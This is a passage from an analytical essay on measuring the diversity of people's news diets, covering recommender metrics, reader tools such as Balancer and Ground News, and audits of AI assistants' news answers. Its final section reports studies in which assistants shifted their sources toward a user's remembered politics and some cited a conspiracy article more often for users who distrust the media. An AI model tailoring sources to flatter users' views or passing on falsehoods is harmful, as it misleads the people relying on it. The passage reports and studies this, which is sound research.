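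The scores are also averaged over individual lists, which does not always match the stated aim. *Recommenders with a mission* says that opinions should balance across all recommendations together, not necessarily within each list. Suppose half of the available opinion articles are left-wing and half right-wing, and the app shows half its users only the left-wing articles and the other half only the right-wing ones. The recommendations are balanced overall, but every list scores 0.56, so the average is also 0.56. This average is more informative about what each reader sees, but it does not measure the overall balance that the paper calls for.

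### Results on Microsoft's news data

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on MIND, a public dataset of how a million users interacted with MSN News, Microsoft's news site, in October and November 2019. For each visit, it lists the articles MSN showed the user, the ones the user clicked and the articles the user had read before. A recommender's task is to rank the articles shown in that visit.

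They compared four neural recommenders, which learn from past clicks to predict future ones, with one that ranks articles by popularity and one that picks at random. The last row of the table shows how close to the top each recommender puts the articles people clicked, with 1 being perfect. The other rows are RADio scores for the top ten articles.

| Score | Four neural recommenders | Most popular | Random |
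|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration (difficulty) | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative Voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Click prediction (NDCG) | 0.41–0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The neural recommenders stay closest to the topics people have read before, so they are the best choice under the liberal model and the worst under the participatory one, where topic Calibration should be high. In 2022, Vrijenhoek and colleagues nevertheless judged them suitable for a public broadcaster with participatory values, because their Fragmentation and Activation were low. The Fragmentation score of 0.88 is low only compared with the random recommender's 0.94, and the paper's table lists medium Activation as the target for the participatory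 model. The 2024 version replaces the broadcaster with an organisation that wants to help people find topics they like, and the results support this example better.

Most of the Fragmentation probably arose before any of these recommenders ranked the articles. If every user had the same candidate articles, ranking them by popularity would give everyone the same list and a score of 0. The popularity ranking scored 0.89 because MSN had already chosen different articles for different users.

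The same prior selection affects the three scores that use the available articles as their context, because those are only the articles that MSN showed on one visit, rarely more than twenty. Sport made up 31.5% of all articles in the training data but only 11.6% of those that MSN showed people. A recommender that kept sport at 11.6% would match its context on sport, and RADio's scores would not reflect that sport's share had already fallen by nearly two-thirds. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that RADio cannot detect a skewed supply. They suggest using an outside reference instead, such as competitors' articles or the distribution of parties in government.

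The random recommender's results are puzzling. Its lists should resemble the available articles, and taken together they did match the share of each topic almost exactly. Yet its individual lists were the furthest from the available articles on all three scores. Any short list will differ from its source by chance, but this should affect the neural recommenders' lists about as much. The researchers may have drawn the random lists differently, since they mention doing this later in their processing. The random recommender's scores fit the critical model best, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues sensibly decline to recommend it.

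Some of the labels are also crude. RADio estimates emotion from the strength of positive or negative wording, and viewpoint from the politicians and parties an article mentions. It counts a person as a minority voice if the software can't match their name to a Wikipedia page, so a shopkeeper from the majority population counts as a minority voice and a famous member of an ethnic minority does not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this rule largely oversimplified, and its results provide little information about minorities.

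RADio also treats all categories as equally different from one another, so replacing one left-wing party with another changes the Representation score as much as replacing it with a far-right party of the same size.

### How much the settings matter

Switching from JS to KL divergence at least triples the Calibration and Fragmentation scores and lowers most of the others, but it barely changes the order of the recommenders. Vrijenhoek and colleagues report that the order stays the same on every score, but their published figures show two exceptions: the popularity ranking moves from third-lowest to lowest on Representation, and it changes places with one of the neural recommenders on Fragmentation. The differences in score are tiny, so neither measure reliably orders recommenders that score this closely.

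Weighting by position has a clearer effect. One of the neural recommenders and the popularity ranking have similar Fragmentation without it, but the neural recommender's lists differ more from user to user once it is applied. The weighted scores change little after about ten articles, because articles further down have so little weight. Without weights or a cut-off, Activation, Representation and Alternative Voices are all zero, since the full list contains the same articles as the context.

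Calibration scores depend heavily on the choice of categories. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues split "sports" into American football, baseball and so on, and divided the other topics in the same way, the average score rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8, even though the recommendations had not changed. Users with longer reading histories had lower scores, which may mean that the recommenders matched their interests better, but a short history would produce a higher score by chance alone.

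In the doctoral thesis *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) examined MIND and three other public datasets of news reading. All four come from commercial outlets and cover short periods, and none includes the weeks around a national election. Researchers therefore can't use them to test whether a recommender informs people before they vote, which is the main thing the liberal model requires of the news.

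The thesis also describes how organisations might choose their own ideal. Interviews at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library showed that these institutions understood diversity in very different ways. At the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, technical, editorial and business staff spent four two-hour workshops designing their own scores, which meant agreeing on what to measure and what to compare it with. This takes longer than adopting a ready-made formula, but the people responsible for the recommender have to say what they want from it.

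### A live news app in 2026

RADio scores the recommended list, but readers of a news app also find articles in other ways. Park audited a live app from January to June 2026, using 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. For 11,440 of the clicks, the app had logged a recommendation list for the same user on the same day. The clicked article was on that list for only 11.29% of those clicks.

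A list of the same length, drawn at random from all the articles the app recommended to anyone that day, would have contained the clicked article in 9.13% of cases. Personal recommendations therefore matched people's clicks slightly better than chance, but the logs do not show whether the recommendations caused the clicks. A user may have clicked before the app produced the list, or never scrolled far enough to see the article there.

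About 65% of clicks came from the app's headline sections, 14% from category pages and 9% from the home feed. A recommender with an excellent RADio score would have little effect on these readers' diets, because most of what they open comes from other parts of the app. Editors who wanted to apply a democratic ideal to the whole app would have to score the headline sections too.

Park's data also complicate the liberal model, under which recommendations should follow the user's preferences. The app let users weight the categories that interested them. The category a user clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time, compared with 62% when Park shuffled the stated interests between users. But the JS divergence between the weights users set and the categories they clicked averaged 0.58. A recommender calibrated to clicks would often differ from one calibrated to stated interests,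 and under the liberal model it is unclear whether clicks or stated interests are the user's real preferences.

### Why a handful of clicks looks narrow

In the raw data, people's clicks seem much narrower than the recommendations they received. The largest category made up 37% of all recommendations but 69% of all clicks. On a scale where 1 means equal shares across categories, the entropy was 0.84 for recommendations and 0.54 for clicks. When Park calculated the entropies for each user separately, the average gap was 0.29.

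Much of that gap for individual users comes from counting. The concentration index (HHI) is the chance that two draws with replacement match. If a person has made n clicks, there is a 1/n chance of drawing the same click twice, and a click always matches itself. Otherwise the chance of a match is the true HHI. The expected result is therefore

expected HHI = HHI + (1 − HHI) / n

Suppose a person is equally interested in ten topics, so the true HHI is 0.10. The HHI measured from five clicks will average 0.10 + 0.90/5 = 0.28. With ten clicks the average is 0.19, and with a hundred it is 0.11. If the app also recommended 60 articles drawn at random, with each topic equally likely, the expected HHI of those recommendations would be 0.115. After five clicks, the person would seem to have chosen a much narrower range of topics than the app offered, although the true shares were identical.

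Weighting by position makes this worse, because most of the weight falls on a few articles. RADio's ten weighted articles are equivalent here to only about five and a half unweighted ones. A list of ten drawn at random from ten equal topics therefore has an expected HHI of 0.26, compared with 0.19 without weighting.

Park used **count matching** to address bias from small numbers of clicks. For each user, Park randomly drew as many recommendations as the user had clicks, calculated the measure, and repeated this 300 times. Any such bias then affects both the clicks and the sampled recommendations. The entropy gap shrank to 0.032 among the 284 users with at least five clicks, and was close to zero (0.010) among those with at least ten.

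Clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations in Park's core group of 251 users, who had at least five clicks on two or more days, twenty recommended articles and two stated interests. The HHI of their clicks was 0.082 higher than that of the matched recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.101), and the largest category's share was 6.9 percentage points higher.

The entropy and HHI results are compatible because Park divided entropy by its maximum for the categories that occur in each sample. The scaled entropy measures how evenly the sample is spread across those categories, regardless of how many there are. Suppose five recommendations cover five topics, while five clicks cover two topics, three on one and two on the other. The scaled entropies are almost equal, at 1 and 0.97, but the HHI is 0.20 for the recommendations and 0.52 for the clicks. An entropy gap near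 zero therefore does not show that people clicked on as wide a range of topics as the app recommended.

The difference in concentration is probably real, but it doesn't prove that readers chose narrowly from what they saw. Most clicks came from headline sections, and the recommendation logs don't include the contents of those sections. If they carried mostly politics, even a person who clicked at random would have a more concentrated diet than the recommended list.

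Park also reports an average JS divergence of 0.471 between recommendations and clicks in the core group. RADio uses the square root of the divergence, which would be about 0.69 here. Count matching makes this number harder to interpret. Subtracting one HHI from another cancels similar biases, but a divergence between two small samples includes the chance variation in both. Two random samples of five items from the same ten equally common topics have an average JS divergence of 0.61. With ten items in each sample, the average is still 0.39.

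Real categories are less evenly used, which reduces the chance variation, and many users had more than ten clicks. Even so, chance may account for a substantial part of the 0.471. An analyst could estimate that part by drawing two samples from the same user's recommendations, each with as many items as the user had clicks, and measuring the divergence between them.

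## Scores and tools offered to readers

A few tools let readers score their own information diets. *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget* (Munson, Lee and Resnick, 2013) describes one that the online magazine Slate released in 2010. It compared a person's browsing history with a list of 112 websites whose politics Gentzkow and Shapiro had measured, then gave the person an isolation score and showed how they compared with other Slate readers. Slate's readers were an unrepresentative comparison group. Muise and colleagues later used slate.com as the cutoff for their narrow list of left-wing sites, so a liberal whose reading was one-sided compared with the average news reader's could still look typical among Slate readers.

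### A tightrope walker in the browser

Munson and colleagues built a browser extension called Balancer, which recorded the user's visits to a list of news sites and political blogs (more than 10,000 of them, according to PBS). Each site had a score between −1 (conservative) and +1 (liberal), such as −0.77 for Fox News, −0.01 for CNN and 0.89 for Think Progress. Balancer averaged the scores across a user's visits and converted the result to a scale from 1 to 11, with 6 as neutral. It showed the result as a small figure on a tightrope, steady near 6 and about to fall at either end of the scale. Users who scored below 5 or above 7 for the week also got links to neutral sites and sites on the other side.

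The researchers chose a midpoint as the reference rather than basing it on what other people read. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show how varied a person's reading is. Someone who splits their visits equally between Fox News and Think Progress averages 0.06, almost the same as someone who reads only CNN.

An earlier version counted only news stories that people opened from the link-sharing sites Digg and Reddit. Of the 178 people who installed it, six read enough stories in three months to complete the experiment. The later version covered all visits to the listed sites in the Chrome browser. Some users saw their score at once, while a control group first saw a 28-day countdown. Munson and colleagues compared each person's reading in the 28 days before installation with their reading in the 28 days after. In the table, a negative change is a move towards conservative sites.

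| Reading before installation | Change, control group | Change, with feedback | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned liberal (6.5 or above) | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.015 |
| Balanced | +0.16 | −0.02 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| Leaned conservative (below 5.5) | +0.83 | +0.99 | +0.16 | 0.67 |

The median liberal-leaning reader started at 7.30, so a move of 0.13 closed about a tenth of the distance to neutral. For someone who made 187 visits a month, Munson and colleagues equate this move to about four extra visits to a strongly right-leaning site, or twenty to a neutral one. The range in their abstract reaches about twice as high, but the upper end seems to come from conservative-leaning readers, for whom the difference could easily be due to chance.

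Those readers moved 0.83 points towards the middle without any feedback, probably because people whose reading is unusually one-sided in one month tend to be less so in the next. Without a control group, the full 0.99-point shift would have looked like Balancer's effect.

Even the result for liberal-leaning readers needs some caution. The difference among balanced readers was slightly larger, although the feedback gave them no reason to change, and it would have looked like an effect if that group had been bigger. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the recommended links. Most people hardly changed their reading and a few changed it a lot, but age, gender, ideology and personality did not predict who those few would be. The users were volunteers, mostly men and mostly liberal, who had chosen to install a tool about balance. Munson and colleagues did not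 test whether anyone's knowledge or opinions improved.

### Ground News and its "blindspots"

Ground News is a commercial website and app that collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets and groups them by story. For each story, it shows what percentage of the articles came from outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right. The site had almost eight million visits in July 2025, according to *The Business of Balance* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

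The company's My News Bias dashboard uses the same labels to summarise the articles a user opens through the service, including the shares from the left, centre and right. Those shares mean little without a reference. On 3 September 2025, the top story on the site was Florida's decision to end vaccine mandates for schools. Of its 69 articles, 37% came from the left, 55% from the centre and 5% from the right. A user who opened articles about it at random would read seven times as many from the left as from the right. Their diet would match the supply exactly, but its JS divergence from an even three-way split would be 0.11.

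Ground News averages outlet ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check. AllSides uses staff reviewers and surveys in which people judge articles without knowing the source. Ad Fontes has trained an AI model on ratings from its politically balanced panels. Media Bias/Fact Check uses human reviewers. Averaging reduces the influence of any one organisation but hides their disagreements, which can matter. In Huszár and colleagues' Twitter study, the apparent effect of ranking on partisan news changed when they switched from AllSides to Ad Fontes ratings. Ad Fontes told CJR that Ground News pays for its ratings. AllSides said Ground News had neither formal permission nor a payment arrangement, and Media Bias/Fact Check said it had no agreement with the company. Ground News declined to discuss its business relationships.

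Ground News calls a story a "blindspot" when outlets on one side covered it far more than outlets on the other. The label describes the outlets' coverage, not the user's reading, so a conservative who also reads the New York Times may already know about a story in the right's blindspot. The coverage percentages also depend on which outlets Ground News collects. If it had fewer right-leaning outlets than left-leaning ones, a story that every outlet covered would still seem neglected on the right.

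Harleen Kaur, chief executive of Ground News, argues that the media split each event into competing narratives and that people lack a simple way to assess the facts. Seeing the different versions side by side could help. CJR mainly objects that a story's truth depends on how closely it matches reality, not on how much it differs from other coverage. Ground News shows factuality ratings only to paying users, so most people see only the political labels. CJR is right that those labels can't replace checking. Three outlets from across the political spectrum can repeat the same mistake, and a user who reads all three would still appear to have a balanced diet.

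Bram (2024), in *Beyond partisan filters*, tested how blindspot stories affect readers by randomly varying the stories in a Ground News newsletter in July 2021 and surveying 1,234 subscribers before and after. He measured four attitudes on each of four stories, and none of the 16 average effects was significant after correction for the number of tests. Three of the stories also did not change the minds of the groups they were most likely to surprise.

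The fourth story reported that the Biden administration would turn back refugees fleeing Cuba by sea. Democrats who received it saw less difference between the parties on the issue, and Republicans became more willing to admit the refugees. Among the 642 people who had definitely opened the newsletter, the Republican result fell just short of statistical significance. Bram suggests this story had an effect because it contradicted what both sides expected of Biden. Subscribers to a newsletter about neglected stories are probably unusually open to such surprises. The experiment tested individual stories, so it does not show how people react to a score for their own reading.

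### Beyond left and right

Balancer and Ground News both reduce politics to a single left-right scale. AllSides' editor, Henry Brechter, told CJR for *Bias Busters* (2025) that his company's own system was too confined to left and right. AllSides is developing AllStances, a tool that would use AI to set out perhaps as many as ten positions on an issue.

A score can also be based on topics. The study behind Whats-My-Info-Diet, a defunct Max Planck web tool, measured the share of each of 18 topics in the tweets a person received and compared these shares mainly with those in newspapers. A browser extension would depend less on Twitter's decisions about data access, because it records what appears on the user's screen.

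Topics and political labels would not have helped the reader who thinks crime keeps rising, because the news reports individual crimes but not their absence. In *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that even accurate reports of rare events mislead people. In a world of eight billion people, something that happens to one person in a billion each month happens eight times a month, so journalists could fill the news with such events without inventing anything.

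The essay compares a village of 100 people with a "global village" of ten billion. Ten anecdotes about bad behaviour in the small village could involve a tenth of its population, so they are evidence about the villagers. In the global village, ten anecdotes involve one person in a billion and are likely to have freakish causes. For example, one man in Israel made dozens of the threats against American Jewish institutions that many people took as a sign that Donald Trump's election had emboldened antisemites.

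Gwern concludes that such anecdotes teach us nothing about people in general. This is convincing for the strangest events but less so for merely uncommon ones. A reader can't tell from a report of one murder whether murder is increasing, but can tell from the number of murders this year and last year.

### A newspaper in true proportion

Gwern proposes that the space a subject receives should reflect its true size. A newspaper that runs a headline for every murder would also have to run one for each murder by which the total fell from the previous year. If a city's murders fell from 300 to 250, the newspaper would run 50 headlines about the decline, a sixth of all its headlines about murder.

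A "proportional newspaper" would divide its pages among the world's regions by population. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would get two pages in a 50-page paper. Kulshrestha found that 80% of the tweets American users received in 2009 came from the United States, the equivalent of 40 pages. The JS divergence between the population shares and the tweet shares is 0.50, about the same as between the New York Times's coverage of causes of death and the death statistics.

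Few Americans would want that newspaper, since they vote in American elections and live under American laws. If the editor reserved half the pages for the reader's own country and divided the rest by population, the United States would get 26 pages and the divergence of the Twitter diet would fall to 0.06. Population is a poor reference for a voter, though it is sensible for someone who wants to know how people live around the world.

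The essay also proposes weighting evidence by sample size. Anyone who writes one page about someone whose dandruff was cured by a remedy would have to write 100 pages about a study of 100 people in which it failed. Researchers do something similar when they pool results from similar studies, giving each study a weight roughly proportional to its number of participants. But sample size doesn't measure quality. A careful trial with 100 people can be better evidence than a thousand testimonials, and a badly designed survey of a million people should not be weighted by its size alone.

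No newspaper could follow the rule, but a personal score could apply it to the time a reader spends on each item. For example, a reader who spent ten minutes on the anecdote and five on the study gave the anecdote two-thirds of their time, although it contains about 1% of the cases. More simply, the essay suggests reading ten random stories instead of the ten most popular, which requires no score.

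*A metric for comparing Social Circles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a score meant to show how far someone's social circle is from a random sample of people. To calculate it, they average their own income with those of the ten most influential people they meet more than once every two months, leaving out relatives and neighbours, and then subtract the median income where they live.

However, a random circle would usually not score zero, because a few high incomes pull an average above the median. If ten people in a circle earn 40,000, the local median, and the eleventh earns a million, the average is about 127,000 and the circle scores about 87,000. To measure how far their circle is from random, the person would need to compare it with many groups of eleven drawn at random from the same area. Even then, the result would describe the people around them rather than their information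 diet, though Eminente and colleagues' findings suggest that people treat acquaintances as a sample of the population.

### Public measures that could feed a personal score

Someone building a tool for readers could use existing ratings of sites and articles. One source is the Iffy Quotient, which the University of Michigan designed to show how much Facebook and Twitter amplify sites that often publish misinformation. *Iffy Quotient* (Resnick, Ovadya and Gilchrist, 2018) describes the calculation, which starts with the 5,000 most popular links on each platform each day and keeps those from sites rated by the company NewsGuard or, failing that, Media Bias/Fact Check. The quotient is the percentage of likes, shares and other engagement with these links that went to "iffy" sites.

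Until 2023, the main version counted links instead of engagement. If 10 of 100 links come from iffy sites but attract half the engagement, the old method gives 10% and the new one 50%.

A personal version could calculate the percentage of a reader's visits that go to iffy sites. The result would not be directly comparable with the platform's quotient, which measures what people engage with rather than what they open. Site ratings are also riskier to apply to one person than to a platform. Resnick and colleagues accept that counting everything on an iffy site overstates the amount of misinformation, but argue that the error is stable enough for comparisons over time. That argument does not hold for a reader who visits an unreliable site only for its football results.

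The University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector would be more useful for checking how much coverage each topic gets, rather than whether the coverage is false. It analyzes the top stories from ten large American publishers, including Breitbart, the Associated Press and the Huffington Post. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) explains that OpenAI's GPT-4o, with human review, labels each article's topic, tone and political lean. A public dashboard then compares the publishers. Gardiner, in *Understanding Media Bias*, reports that Fox News published 376 articles on violent crime between January and mid-June 2024, more than any of the other publishers, and that crime made up 25% of its political coverage.

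PennMAP, the project that runs the dashboard, considers selective coverage a bigger problem than outright lies because each statement in it can pass a fact check. It declines to rank publishers by bias or decide what is true, saying its own judgements would be biased too. It also polls Americans every week about which topics they know of, so it has data on what people believe as well as what the media cover.

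A tool could compare a reader's topics with those of all ten publishers over the same weeks. An election or a war would then raise the share of politics in both the diet and the reference, which would solve a problem with the three days of newspapers that Kulshrestha and colleagues used. But the ten national publishers leave out local news, so the diet of a reader who follows their town council closely would look distorted.

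### Language models as classifiers

Language models can label each article separately, so articles from the same outlet can get different scores. Their accuracy depends on the task. In the studies of Facebook described earlier, one model nearly always recognised political posts, but another model's scores for slant matched human ratings only roughly. Such rough scores are useful when averaged over hundreds of articles but unreliable for a single article.

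*From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) points out that models also have biases. If a model places every article too far to the left by the same amount, the difference between a reader's diet and a reference scored by the same model is still correct, but a message that the reader's diet "leans left" could be wrong. If the model misjudges only some outlets or subjects, the comparison with the reference can be wrong too.

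Several proposals would go further and check what each article claims. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of AI, includes a tool that highlights misleading rhetoric and misrepresented sources while a person reads. *Design Sketches* estimates that an hour's reading contains 600 sentences. Five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence (a token is a short piece of text) would use three million tokens, which at the time cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds. Sorting articles by topic would cost about a hundredth as much if the same hour consisted of ten articles and each took 3,000 tokens. A reader could therefore have every article sorted and pay for detailed checks on only a few.

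### Chasing the score, and the cost of being watched

A reader who tries to improve a score like Balancer's has an incentive to visit the most partisan sites on the other side. Suppose they have made 100 visits to a site that scores +0.4. Adding 100 visits to a neutral site would only lower their average to +0.2, but adding 50 visits to a site at −0.8 would bring it to zero. Opening a page counts as a visit even if they don't read it. Zhou and colleagues found that people with more politically varied diets saw more unreliable pages, so a better balance could easily come with more falsehoods.

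Resnick and colleagues warn that efforts to improve a metric may not improve what it stands for. Readers who game a private score mislead only themselves, but Munson and colleagues also suggested displaying people's balance beside their comments on news sites, which would give commenters a reason to mislead others. Forethought, discussing scores for AI systems, recommends varying the calculation so that nobody can optimise for one formula. It would probably help readers more to show them the sites and topics behind their score, and to count reading time instead of visits.

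Any such score also requires a record of what someone reads. As soon as someone installed Balancer, it sent the previous month's visits to a server, and it kept sending new ones. Munson and colleagues limited the privacy risk by encrypting the connection, recording only visits to listed news sites, and not collecting email or IP addresses. The score reveals fairly little, since it correlated at only 0.28 with users' stated politics, but the pages someone reads can reveal much more, such as an illness they have been reading about.

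The safest design analyses the record on the reader's own device. This is easy with a list of site scores, which the device can download once. With a language model, the device must either run the model or send the articles to the company that does. Ground News can avoid tracking people across the web by counting only what they open through its service, but then it misses the rest of their diet. Someone who opens two articles there each morning and watches Fox News every evening would get a score based only on those articles.

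## AI assistants: measuring a diet of generated answers

A survey by the regulator Ofcom found that one in five Britons now use AI to get news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026). In the Reuters Institute's international survey for 2026, 10% of respondents got news from AI chatbots (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

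An assistant writes each answer for one person, so there may be no shared article for a researcher to label and count. The conversation is private, and browsing records show at most that it took place. Topic shares also mean less than they do for a newspaper or a feed, because the user's questions largely set the topics. If someone asks an assistant ten questions about football, the answers will all be about football.

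Researchers can still measure which sources an answer cites, which claims it makes or leaves out, and how answers to the same question differ between users.

### Which sources assistants cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations held between March and May 2025 on a public website where people compare the answers of two AI search models. The conversations involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 32,865 (9%) led to news outlets. The table covers only those news citations. The concentration index (HHI) is calculated from the published shares of the top twenty outlets.

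| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of the top twenty outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| HHI | 0.08 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets, among those with a rating | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

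(Yang's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but Google's shares would then add up to 102%.)

OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few outlets, with Reuters receiving 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. Many other outlets reprint reports from these two news agencies, so someone who reads several newspapers may also depend on these agencies more than the number of newspapers suggests.

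Yang measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every cited outlet has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet has nearly all of them. Perplexity has a higher Gini coefficient than Google because it cites hundreds of outlets only once or twice, even though its top twenty outlets have a smaller share of its citations. If an assistant cites twenty outlets ten times each, then adds eighty more that it cites once each, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.51, which looks like a narrower diet, while the HHI falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

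Yang concludes that the citations have a pronounced liberal bias. Left-leaning outlets outnumber right-leaning ones by at least nineteen to one, but most citations go to centrist outlets, and which outlets count as centrist depends on the scoring. An outlet's score reflects whether Democratic or Republican voters shared its links on Twitter. This method places the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian in the centre, while Sina, a Chinese web portal, and RBC, a Russian business site, lean left. The study also has no data on the articles that each model could have cited, so it cannot show whether the models favour left-leaning outlets or search an index that contains more of them.

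Ordinary search has a similar lean. In a 2025 study that Yang summarises, Jaidka and Furniturewala ran more than 80,000 queries from 11 countries through Google News and a tool that combined an OpenAI model with a news search. The AI tool's sources leaned slightly less left than Google's, but more of them were low quality.

### How far the sources differ from Google's

For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to Google and to GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller OpenAI model, with web search on. They also collected Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its results, which appeared for 58% of the queries.

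| Share of citations or results | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedias and reference works | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

The OpenAI model cited a median of three sources, while Google's first page listed nine or ten. But few people open ten search results, so someone who used to read one page per search may now get information from three.

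*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI Overviews and ordinary Google results shared 68% of their hundred most-cited sites across all queries, but for a given query, only 18% of the sources in either list appeared in both. Pooling queries can hide such differences. If one system cites Wikipedia on taxes and Reuters on trade, and the other does the reverse, their pooled lists are identical, but a person who asks about taxes gets a different source from each.

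Citations are also an imperfect record of what a reader took in. Huang and colleagues found that generated summaries drew more on Wikipedia and less on social media than their citation lists implied. They also cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Some cited sources may be AI-generated too. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of four assistants in which a detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes.

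### The EBU and BBC study of accuracy

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, together with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

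They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37% of theirs.

Assistants were already improving, as the figure in the BBC's own part of the research fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television, but they are weak evidence about the models people use now.

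The test was also harder than ordinary use in one respect, because the questions told assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists judged how the assistants had treated their employer's work. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and some of that variation may come from differences in how strict the journalists were.

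The study measures the accuracy of answers, so an assistant could answer all 30 questions perfectly and still give its users a very lopsided picture of the world if they asked it only about wars. The rating for context comes closest to measuring what an answer leaves out. For example, ChatGPT told VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. But the source had investigated only 29 of those events in detail, so the share was 86%.

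A later test of falsehoods was more favourable to assistants. In August 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Questions built on a false premise test whether an assistant notices it, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would meet a falsehood.

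### Whether conversation narrows the questions

In an early experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, published in 2024, participants who explored political topics with a language model asked more questions aimed at confirming their existing views than those who used conventional web search. This happened even when the underlying sources were balanced. The tendency was stronger when the model expressed the participant's own opinion. Models are much more capable now, so the size of the effect may have changed.

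People may put more of their opinion into a full question than into a few search terms. Someone who would type "carbon tax effects" into Google might ask an assistant why carbon taxes hurt poor families. The wording then influences the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries and found that the position a model expressed shifted with the user's terminology, premises, and stated ideology.

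Two people with opposite views could therefore get different accounts from an assistant that has no information about either of them. A test that gives every simulated user the same question would not detect this. In Robertson and colleagues' study of Google, too, most of the separation between partisans came from what they typed and clicked.

### What one remembered sentence changes

The EBU report gives two answers under the label "Different 'facts' for different users", but they came from different assistants, each instructed to use a different broadcaster's reports. Asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that the trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT that it mainly targeted the European Union. The example therefore does not show what either assistant would have told two users who asked in the same way.

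To isolate the effect of memory, Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, varied only what the model was told about the user. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, a search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning outlets, three from the centre, three from right-leaning outlets and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Before the question, the model received either no memory or one of nine short notes about the user, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Ten repetitions of every combination produced 3,000 answers.

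Political balance in the table is the number of right-leaning outlets among the first three citations minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by three (or by the number of citations if there were fewer). It runs from −1 to +1.

| Remembered about the user | What changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning outlet | Outlet among first three citations | +33 points |
| Likes a named centrist outlet | Outlet among first three citations | +33 points |
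| Likes a named right-leaning outlet | Outlet among first three citations | +39 points |
| Republican | Political balance | +0.125 |
| Democrat | Political balance | −0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Political balance | +0.123 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | False article cited anywhere | +6.3 points |

Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one changes the balance of three citations by 0.67. An average shift of 0.125 is therefore equivalent to one such replacement in about every five answers. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect. Neither did the user's occupation, though Hagar chose two jobs that strongly predict how Americans vote.

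Personalisation can bring a diet closer to one reference while moving it away from another. Without memory, all six models favoured left-leaning outlets, although the available articles were balanced. GPT-6.1 Sol leaned furthest, at −0.36. The Republican memory moved it by +0.24, to −0.12, so a Republican's sources were closer to the mix of available articles than those of a user for whom the model had no memory. But the two users' sources also became less alike, so fragmentation increased.

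The 6.3-point increase in citations of false articles comes mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the false article in 24% of answers without a memory and in 54% when the user distrusted the media. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20%, which was not statistically significant, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell slightly. The three OpenAI models never cited the false article.

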